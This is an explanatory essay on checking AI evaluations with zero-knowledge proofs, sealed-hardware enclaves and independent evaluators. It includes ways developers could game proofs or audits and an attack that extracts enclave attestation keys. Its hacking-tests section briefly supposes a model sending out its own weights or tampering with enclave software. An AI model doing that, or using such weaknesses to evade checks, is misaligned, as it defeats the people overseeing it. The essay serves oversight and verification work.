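Running a language model mostly means multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers, and there is a quick way to check a multiplication. Suppose the table has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The correct output is (17, 39). Before the calculation, a checker picks two secret random numbers, such as 7 and 2, and combines the rows into 7 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (13, 22). When the output arrives, she computes 7 × 17 + 2 × 39 = 197 from the output and 13 × 5 + 22 × 6 = 197 from the input, and sees that they match. If the output had been (17,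 40), the first sum would have been 199 and the two would not have matched.

Combining rows with random numbers saves no work on a table with two rows, but a checker can also combine thousands of rows into one. A wrong output gets through only if its errors cancel, which is very unlikely when the random numbers come from a large range. *Maverick* (2026) uses this kind of check on Llama 4. The model's weights take up about 400 GB, but the client stores only 3.3 GB.

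The simple check doesn't work for a closed model if the developer has to prepare the combined row, because anyone who knows the random numbers can make errors cancel. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to the numbers in the calculation before the random numbers exist. The random numbers usually come from a hash of everything committed so far, so the developer can't choose them. Extra random values mask the weights. Because the developer has to commit to a record of the whole calculation, producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model.

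### The first general demonstration

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for evaluations of many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no conversation between the two sides. Their method has four steps:

1. Software converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic operations, and produces two keys. The developer uses one to make proofs, and anyone can use the other to check them.
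2. The developer runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and records the outputs.
3. For each input, the developer proves that weights with a particular hash produce the recorded output.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, along with the score.

The model's weights stay secret, but the test inputs are public. The proof also reveals the model's general architecture, such as whether it is a transformer, the design behind most language models.

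The developer can choose whether to reveal the model's outputs. The simplest package includes all of them, so readers can calculate the score themselves and look for problems that an average hides, such as a face recognition system working best on white men. But a competitor could use the outputs to train a copycat model. To avoid this, the developer can make one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the scoring code.

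The models in the demonstration were small. One recognised handwritten digits, and its complete set of proofs took up less than 100 MB. Another was a GPT-2-style language model, which South and colleagues tested on a sample of programming problems. A language model needs a proof for every token it generates, but several machines can produce these proofs at the same time because the text is already finished.

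These proofs show only that a model with the stated score exists, so the developer could still sell a different one. South and colleagues therefore let customers challenge a reply they receive. The developer must then prove that the reply came from weights with the same hash as those of the evaluated model. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of its replies, 59 random challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of those replies.

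### Whoever computes the proof sees the questions

Whoever computes a proof normally needs every input to the calculation, including both the model's weights and the test questions. If the developer computes it, the model stays secret but the developer sees the whole test, just as it does when an evaluator uses its API.

The evaluator can at least keep the answer key secret. The developer proves which outputs its model gave, and the evaluator marks them. If a program does the marking, the evaluator could add a second proof that the marks follow from an answer key it committed to earlier. Outsiders could then check the whole calculation without seeing the answers. This wouldn't work if human experts did the marking, because their judgment isn't a calculation.

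The evaluator could instead produce the proof, which would keep the test secret but require the developer to hand over the weights. If the weights are already public, the developer gives up nothing. The evaluator could run a secret test on its own machines and prove the score to everyone else, using a proof system that hides the inputs. This is hardest to arrange for the leading closed models.

Other cryptographic methods can compute on data that neither side reveals. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several machines so that none can read the data, and fully homomorphic encryption works directly on encrypted numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add a lot of overhead to ordinary computation. Sealed hardware adds less overhead but requires trusting its manufacturer.

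### How long a million tokens would take

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares the speed of three proof systems in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published the oldest, zkLLM, in 2024. FlashProve and Solberg's Sable both date from 2026. The last column converts the measured speeds into hours for a million tokens on one graphics processor (GPU). A test with 1,000 questions might use that many tokens, if each question and answer together take about 1,000.

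| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Zero-knowledge | Hours for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes | 109 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 | No | 4.3–6.7 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | 0.56 (parameters used) | Yes | 2.5 |

At zkLLM's speed, proofs for the 32.5-billion-parameter model in the second row would take about 270 hours. Some of the improvement comes from newer GPUs, and the systems don't prove quite the same thing. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkLLM as covering only parts of a model's computation. The paper's own system proves every token of a reply, but at 86 tokens per minute for Google's Gemma 3, it would need about eight days to prove a million tokens.

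Sable is already cheap. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Solberg uses, it would cost $11 to $17 per million tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and an observer could reconstruct the weights after about 19,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are public.

FlashProve hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) is by Roy Rinberg and Alex Allain of Anthropic, with Alessandro Chiesa, Miranda Christ, Rahul Dalal, Giacomo Fenzi, Ben Mayer and Guy Weissenberg. Most of the outside authors work at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, or at MIT. Constantin reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At that speed, a million tokens would have taken more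 than a year and a half.

The 2.5-hour figure depends on how much FlashProve checks. It works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the model's most likely next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. For longer answers, an optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. The speed also depends on proving 24 stretches at once, which takes about 9 seconds per stretch. *Maverick* cites 58.8 seconds for a single stretch.

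*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each proof is about 19 MB and takes 21 seconds to check on one processor thread. A thousand proofs would total about 19 GB and take about six hours to check, without a GPU.

Anthropic could one day use FlashProve to vouch for its own models, so outsiders need a way to check that its proof checker works correctly. The code is public, and the team proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean. The team also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

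### Long tests and ordinary use

Proofs can't yet cover a hacking test like Zero Energy, mainly because of its length. Processing time might be manageable. If one attempt used 100 million tokens, the largest budget in the AISI experiment that OpenAI cited, a proof at FlashProve's speed would take about ten days on one GPU, or a few hours on a hundred. But a model breaking into a network has to keep track of a long history of commands and results. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, perhaps 750 words. Sable has handled 16,384, but ran out of GPU memory when Solberg tried twice that.

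Even a proof of every token in such a run would cover only what the model wrote. It wouldn't show that the network responded as the evaluator described.

Proving every reply to ordinary customers would also take too much computation, since FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. If a company instead proved one reply in every thousand, chosen at random after it had sent them, its GPU time would rise by 7 to 10 per cent. At that rate, the 59 checks needed to catch a 5 per cent substitution would take about 59,000 replies. Evaluators and customers would have to use the same published commitment, and the evaluator could then show that customers were getting the model it had tested.

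### The model in the proof

The model in the proof may differ slightly from the one customers use, because FlashProve and Sable both convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. They do this because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Models normally run on rounded decimal arithmetic, where the result can change with the order in which the hardware adds the numbers.

Solberg compared Sable's converted version of Qwen2.5 with the original. Their most likely next token differed at 13.7 per cent of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. On MMLU, the converted version scored 81.8 per cent and the original scored 83.2. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another.

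These differences in score are small, but rounding can also change how a model behaves. When Solberg gave school mathematics problems to another model, Qwen3-32B, the converted version began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Solberg's tests measured knowledge, arithmetic and next-word prediction, so it is unclear whether conversion also affects how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A safety evaluator would have to test that separately, unless the developer also served the converted model to its customers. Serving the converted model is feasible with Sable, whose version of Qwen2.5 generates text slightly faster than a common 8-bit version for one user, and at 79 per cent of that version's speed for 32 users at once.

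In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving replies from a model running on ordinary software. The work is at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the proofs reveal nothing is incomplete.

A developer could also use randomness to influence the result. Chatbots usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so a developer could run a question several times and prove only the answer it liked best. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies. It also proves that the reply ended where the model stopped. FlashProve checks neither, so it would accept a reply that the developer had cut off before the dangerous part. An evaluator would probably notice if many answers stopped mid-sentence, but a cut at the end of a paragraph is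 harder to spot.

### A valid proof of a misleading score

A correct proof can still mislead. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider who knew the audit data in advance could certify a model as more than 99 per cent accurate when it scored less than 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, since the model did get that score on the audit data, but the audit data was no longer a fair test of that model.

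Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found that six were at least partly exposed to this problem. Three of the six were exposed as described, and the other three would be exposed if the auditor followed their designers' suggestion to use public data.

Most of the experiments used decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, on tables of data such as credit records. The experiments with neural networks were preliminary. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how far a developer could inflate a language model's score, but the logical problem is the same for any model. If OpenAI had proved that o3 scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, the proof would have ruled out an invented score but wouldn't have shown whether access to the problems had helped.

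### Fixing the model before drawing the test

Luck and colleagues address this by fixing the order of events. The provider commits to its model before the auditor draws the test questions at random, so it can't tailor the model to them. The auditor then sends the questions over, and the provider proves how the committed model did on them.

They also work out how much a pass guarantees. Suppose the auditor will tolerate an error rate of *t*, and passes any model whose measured error rate on *n* questions is at most *t* + δ, where δ is a margin for luck. If a model's true error rate is above *t* + 2δ, its chance of passing is at most

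e^(−2*n*δ²)

A model whose true error rate is at most *t* has at most the same chance of failing. With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, that chance is about 1 in 3,000.

Safety tests are usually much smaller. With 300 questions, keeping the chance of error below 5 per cent requires a margin of about 7 points. An evaluator whose limit for unsafe answers was 5 per cent would have to pass a model with a measured rate of 12 per cent, and could be confident only that its true rate was below 19 per cent. The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation lowers the 19 per cent figure to about 16 per cent, which is still a weak guarantee for a model with millions of users.

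The guarantee also covers only questions drawn from the same source as the test. An insurer can sample test questions from its past claims, but a safety evaluator has no equivalent list of everything a malicious user might ask about pathogens. The evaluator has to write the questions, and a proof can't show that they resemble real requests.

The same order of events would help with Cruz and Aji's sealed exam. The developer could commit to a model before the exam and then prove that this model produced the answers, which would replace its promise not to change the model. The evaluator could likewise commit to a large pool of questions, wait for the developer to commit to a model, and let a public random number pick the questions. Neither side could then adapt its choice to the other's.

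The developer still sees the selected questions when it computes the proof, so the evaluator can't safely use them to test that developer's next model. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses data that the provider has largely seen. Fresh questions can easily be generated for a test like MedPhysBench, which uses programs to write them, but a single audit could use up all of FrontierMath's questions.

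## Can sealed hardware keep both the test and the model secret?

Whoever computes a zero-knowledge proof normally has to see both the model and the test, so one side gives up its secret. An enclave could avoid this. It is a protected environment inside a computer, whose contents even the company running the computer should be unable to read or change. The developer sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

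In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced that they had tested a commercial model inside a sealed hardware enclave. The trial showed that the method is practical. But the enclave ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust the company whose model they were testing.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on that trial, describe how an enclave should work:

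1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program. These hashes are the enclave's measurements.
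4. The enclave creates a pair of keys for receiving data. The hardware then signs a report that contains the measurements and the public key of that pair. This signed report is the attestation.
5. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the software they agreed to run. They also check that the report includes a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
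6. If everything matches, each side encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it in.

A measurement is only a hash, so the evaluator can't tell from it what the software does. To find out, the evaluator needs a reproducible build, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same program file. Anyone can then read the source code, build the program and compare its hash with the measurement. Without a reproducible build, the evaluator knows that the enclave is running a particular file but can't confirm that it came from the published code. Not everyone has to rebuild the program, because one person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substitution.

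The software also has to be safe. If it included a remote login, an administrator could pass the attestation check and then log in and change the program.

The chip's lowest-level software is closed-source, so everyone has to trust Intel or AMD for that part. Trask and colleagues point out that all users of the hardware get the same version, which stops an operator from installing a special one to spy on a particular customer.

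### Hiding the code as well as the data

These checks protect a single customer from a cloud company. In an AI test, the developer and the evaluator may also distrust each other, so both have to approve the software that will handle their data. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes two numbers and reports only which is larger. Each checks that an enclave is running that program, then enters their wealth.

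AI developers can't be this open, because the code that runs a model may contain trade secrets. The proposed solution is to let the developer hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions on a public list. The list can include functions that add or multiply tables of numbers, but not functions that send data over a network. An automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only listed functions. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send the test questions out, even without knowing what it computes. The evaluator can hide parts of its own grading code in the same way.

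PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, collects the code and data from both sides and runs the test only after both approve it. The two sides also agree in advance on who will receive the results.

### The first test of a commercial model

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, a platform that can run secret tests under five arrangements: trusting the developer, trusting the test's owner, trusting a third party, using a hardware enclave, or using secure multi-party computation. They tried it only on public models and datasets.

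OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes another trial from that year, with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They ran GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial exercised the software, but the model and the dataset were both already public, so neither side had anything to keep secret.

In the 2026 trial, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret prompts from the reserve that MLCommons keeps for AILuminate. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. It ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU, while Intel's TDX technology encrypted the main memory.

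AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and AVERI never saw the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

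Outsiders can't learn anything from the trial about how safe Gemini is, because nobody published a score from either test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), contains no results, and the technical report doesn't give the number of prompts.

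The technical report includes no attestation that a reader could verify, and 15 of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Even a verifiable attestation would have covered only how the model produced its answers. AVERI's staff marked those answers outside the enclave, so anyone relying on the marks would have to trust AVERI.

Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights Google submitted were the ones its customers use. AVERI could test this fairly easily by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and to Google's public service and comparing the answers.

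Unlike in medicine, "double-blind" here means that neither side sees the other's confidential material. The graders may still know which model they are grading.

The main benefit for MLCommons is that it may be able to reuse its reserve prompts. An enclave that works as intended would let MLCommons repeat the comparison between regular and reserve prompts on each of a developer's new models. AVERI's report to Google could still reveal something about the prompts. More detail about what went wrong makes it easier for Google to fix the model, but also to guess the prompts.

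### What Google still controlled

Google DeepMind's announcement says without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report makes a more careful claim and lists three weaknesses. The table adds a fourth, physical access to the machine.

| Risk | Intended safeguard | What AVERI had to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Google's code copies the prompts | AVERI reads the code, or the hidden parts use only listed functions | Google's good faith for some of the code |
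| The operating system doesn't match its public source code | Anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes | An outside check of Google's build process |
| The attestation is false | Each side checks it independently | Google's own service, which signed and verified it |
| Someone tampers with the machine | The operator's physical security | Google's data-centre staff |

The first weakness was that AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of the code. Gemini uses some of Google's own software components, and rewriting the model to use only open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The model exchanged data with the rest of the enclave through a local connection, which makes an accidental leak less likely but doesn't show what the uninspected code did.

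The second concerns Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that supplied the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, and Google publishes the expected measurements. But each build also uses private signing keys, so outsiders can't produce an identical file.

These weaknesses matter more if the evaluator is worried about deliberate cheating than about accidental retention. Under an ordinary zero-retention agreement, the most likely failure is probably that test data stays in a forgotten error log or backup. The enclave protects well against that, because its memory is encrypted and the operator shuts it down after the test. It gives much less protection against a developer that sets out to cheat, since Google supplied the hidden code, the operating system and the service used to verify both.

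Physical access makes this worse. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access to current server chips to extract their attestation keys, including from chips with TDX, the Intel technology used in the Gemini trial. Someone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a machine with no protection. The same weakness affects attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. That position is defensible for most customers, who mainly want protection from hackers and can rely on a cloud company to guard its buildings. But the chip makers are assuming that the operator will keep intruders away from the machine. That is little help to an evaluator who wants protection from the operator because the operator is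 also the developer under test.

Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break an enclave's guarantees. The attack shows that an operator could in principle break them alone. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave users now check whether a machine is in a secure data centre. This check helps against a stranger with a server at home, but in the Gemini trial it would only have confirmed that the machine belonged to Google.

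There is no sign that Google tampered, and it had little reason to. The model was small and more than a year old, and nobody was going to publish its score. Google's cloud business also depends on customers trusting its enclaves. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it had built a platform with Apple for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple users' AI requests. But the temptation to tamper would be much greater in a test that decided whether a company could sell its best model.

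### Who else could run the machine?

The evaluator could ask for a different cloud company to host the enclave, but a host able to defeat the enclave could then steal the model. The weights of a leading model are usually worth far more than a set of test questions, so a developer may refuse, especially if the host is a rival. A developer that already runs its models on a rented cloud has less reason to object to using that cloud company, which it already trusts with its weights.

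Both sides might accept a government body as the host. NIST has begun collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, though this doesn't mean NIST will run the machines.

If the developer remains the host, an outside security firm could at least read the hidden code under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the code can send data out. Such reviews are expensive and have gaps. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute, another Google service that uses enclaves, and read the source code of one of its servers. But the review excluded the enclave platform, which an evaluator would need someone to check for hardware and attestation problems.

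An evaluator could also repeat the test on several makes of enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of three makes has a 2 per cent chance of being broken, independently of the others. The chance that all three are broken, so that someone could fake every result, is less than 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one is broken and leaks the test or the model is almost 6 per cent. An evaluator with dangerous questions should probably use only one make.

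The same technology can help when the developer and the host are different organisations. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that MedPerf, a system for testing medical AI on hospital data, can now also run in Google Cloud enclaves, which hide the patients' data and the developer's code from each other. In that case Google usually only provides the hardware and has much less stake in the score.

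### Letting customers check which model they get

The Gemini trial had no way for a customer to find out whether Google was serving the model that AVERI had tested. Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a system that does this in three steps:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer makes a smaller version inside an enclave by storing its weights less precisely. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the two versions.
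2. A second enclave receives the encrypted model and the encrypted test. It runs the test, marks the answers and publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking code.
3. When a customer uses the model, a third enclave compares the hash of the loaded model with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the customer's prompt, the reply and the test result.

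This supports two of the six claims better than the Gemini trial did. First, the marking happens inside the enclave, so the attestation covers the score as well as the answers. This requires a program to do the marking. Second, customers can check every reply, which is good evidence that the result applies to the model in use. A customer who gets a dangerous answer can also prove to a regulator that it came from a model that passed the test.

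Any update to the model changes its hash, so the developer would have to repeat the test each time. That is reasonable for an automated test but slow and expensive for one that experts mark by hand.

The first step is less convincing. An attestation can show that the smaller version came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If the developer tests the smaller version but sells the full one, customers have to assume that the result applies to both. Converting a model for a zero-knowledge proof raises the same problem.

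Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves on ordinary processors, without a GPU. They compared the enclave with three unprotected machines, using 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, the multiple-choice test.

| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
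|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was 110 times slower than the GPU and cost 48 times as much. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the cost of the unprotected four-core machine. At these speeds, a million-token test would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with about 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

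Most of the slowdown came from not having a GPU. With the same four cores, the enclave was only 10 per cent slower than the unprotected machine. It cost twice as much because it needed a computer with twice as many cores as it used.

The enclave probably didn't cause the lower accuracy either. All three machines without a GPU ran a compressed version of the model, with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, and allowed it less text at a time. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the differences among those three could easily be chance. The marking software also counted some of the enclave's answers as wrong because it couldn't read them. Leaving those out raised the enclave's accuracy to 57.4 per cent.

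### Enclaves on graphics processors

GPUs that can run in an enclave, such as the H100, remove most of this slowdown. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to cut the overhead to as little as five times. Rajore and colleagues had measured a much smaller overhead in 2024 by running models on an H100 with and without its protected mode. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, took 1 per cent longer per sample. BERT, a far smaller language model, took about 18 per cent longer, perhaps because fixed delays matter more when there is little to compute. These figures are rough because the team timed only ten samples for each model.

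Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their system below 5 per cent, but they took the number from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chip, and didn't report a measurement from the Gemini trial. Even so, computing time is no longer the main obstacle. They found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort.

Cryptography is still much slower. In the TRUCE experiments, secure multi-party computation took about 230 times as long as an unprotected GPU for Llama 2, and the two sides would have had to exchange 199 terabytes to complete a 5,153-item test. FlashProve's zero-knowledge proofs add less overhead, but still far more than an enclave does. However, neither method depends on a chip maker or a locked data centre.

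A GPU enclave can also run a model in its usual number format, as long as the model fits in memory. The H100 in the Gemini trial has 80 GB. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name a multi-chip enclave as their next step. Until someone demonstrates one in a real evaluation, the evidence for secret tests in enclaves comes from models much smaller than those that worry safety evaluators most.

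### Checking the questions inside an enclave

Enclaves could also help outsiders find faults in a secret test. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor write a program to examine the questions, run it inside the enclave, and receive only its findings. The program could look for duplicates, for example, or flag questions that an unusually large number of models get wrong, as the Stanford researchers do. Before the program runs, the enclave can check the questions against the evaluator's published commitment.

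This would expose less of the test than a reading room, though an expert would still have to read the flagged questions.

### Hacking tests

A hacking test like Zero Energy is harder to put in an enclave, because the model has to send commands to a network and read the replies. If the simulated network sits outside the enclave, a capable hacking model might use its connection to that network to send out its own weights. Limiting how much data can leave would help, because a hundred million tokens of commands come to roughly 0.4 GB of text, while the weights of Llama 4 take up about 400 GB.

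Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This is doubtful given their own account of attestation. The enclave measures software as it loads, and they warn elsewhere that an administrator with a remote login could change the program after the enclave had sent out its signed hash. A model that broke into the running software might be able to do the same, so the evaluator would need a separate way to detect such tampering.

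## What makes an evaluator independent enough to hold the secret?

Even with sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs, somebody still has to write the questions, decide which answers are right, guard the file and report the result. Outsiders need to know whether anyone with a stake in the score can influence that work. Calling an evaluator "independent" could mean several things, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

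- Who pays the evaluator?
- Who chooses it?
- Who controls its access to the model?
- Who can block or edit what it publishes?
- Who checks its work?

An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not in others. A non-profit that takes no money from AI companies may still need a company's permission to test its next model. Epoch could test any company's model on FrontierMath, but had to ask OpenAI before revealing who had paid for the problems.

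### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

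About half of 473 plants, chosen at random, came under new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. Other technical staff later repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations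 on average, mostly at the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. The regulator could also punish plants for bad readings, which gave them a reason to clean up. Honest AI evaluations would make models safer only if somebody acted on the results.

AI evaluation has few safeguards for evaluator independence. Government institutes and some non-profits don't charge the developers they test, which removes one conflict of interest. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which leading AI companies generally choose and pay for their own evaluations. The paper compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that was refused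 a top rating by one agency could go to another. Evaluators aren't randomly assigned to developers, and repeat checks are rare. Epoch did run its own test of OpenAI's o3, and its result differed from OpenAI's.

A regulator would also have to recheck a larger share of reports than in an industry with many audits. Suppose it rechecks one report in five. An auditor who files ten false reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked, but an evaluator who files four has only a 59 per cent chance. To raise the evaluator's chance to 90 per cent, the regulator would have to recheck about 44 per cent of reports.

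### Who runs today's secret tests

The table applies the five questions to several evaluators. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses it | Who controls access | Who can limit publication | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | The government | The developer, by agreement | The government, and the developer for confidential details | Other institutes, in occasional joint tests |
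| METR | Donors, including AISI | METR and the developer | The developer | The developer, to a varying extent | No regular outside checker |
| AVERI | Donors, including AI company employees | AVERI and the developer | The developer | Depends on the agreement | No regular outside checker |
| MLCommons | Member companies | Its members | The developer, if it hosts the model | MLCommons | No regular outside checker |
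| Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Scale AI, part-owned by Meta | Scale AI | The developer, through its API | Scale AI | No regular outside checker |

METR relies on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading ones. However, it makes "significant" use of free tokens from AI companies in its research, engineering and evaluations. A company that disliked a report could stop providing the tokens.

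AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Unlike METR, it accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, presents these donors as insiders who want more accountability. They may well be, but they often own shares in their employers, so AVERI should at least disclose which companies they work for. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI products. It gains if audits become common, so it has little reason to want a particular developer to pass.

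Many companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, fund MLCommons, so no single one can easily cut off its funding. But its members also help to run the organisation and design its tests. MINT Research reports that MLCommons describes AILuminate as privately administered. That should keep the hidden prompts away from members' engineers, but outsiders have to trust MLCommons on this.

Scale AI has the most obvious conflict of interest. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Meta's shares reportedly carry no votes, but Scale ranks Meta's models against its rivals' using questions that outsiders can't read. Readers therefore can't rule out that Scale has favoured Meta, although the conflict isn't evidence that it has. Scale could reduce the doubt by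 giving the hidden questions and the marking to an organisation that no developer owns.

### What AEF-1 requires

In December 2025, a group of evaluators launched the AI Evaluator Forum and published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Speakers at the launch included staff from METR, AVERI and the research organisation RAND. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, helped write the standard and explains how it meets each of the five requirements:

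1. Sufficient access and resources. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, the public report has to admit it.
2. Few conflicts of interest. An evaluator may accept money to cover its costs, but the payment can't depend on the results. It must disclose its funding, and no developer may control its work.
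3. Freedom to analyse. The evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report. The developer sees a draft so that it can point out confidential business information.
4. Clear methods and results. The report lists the tests, the settings, the versions of the model and how long the evaluator had access.
5. Protection of sensitive information. The evaluator withholds dangerous details and protected trade secrets, but the developer can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. The evaluator also states whether any cuts affect its conclusions.

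For the first requirement, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the evaluator must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally could also examine its internal workings. It also needs enough time and computing power to follow up on what it finds. Kalkar and colleagues cite a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares.

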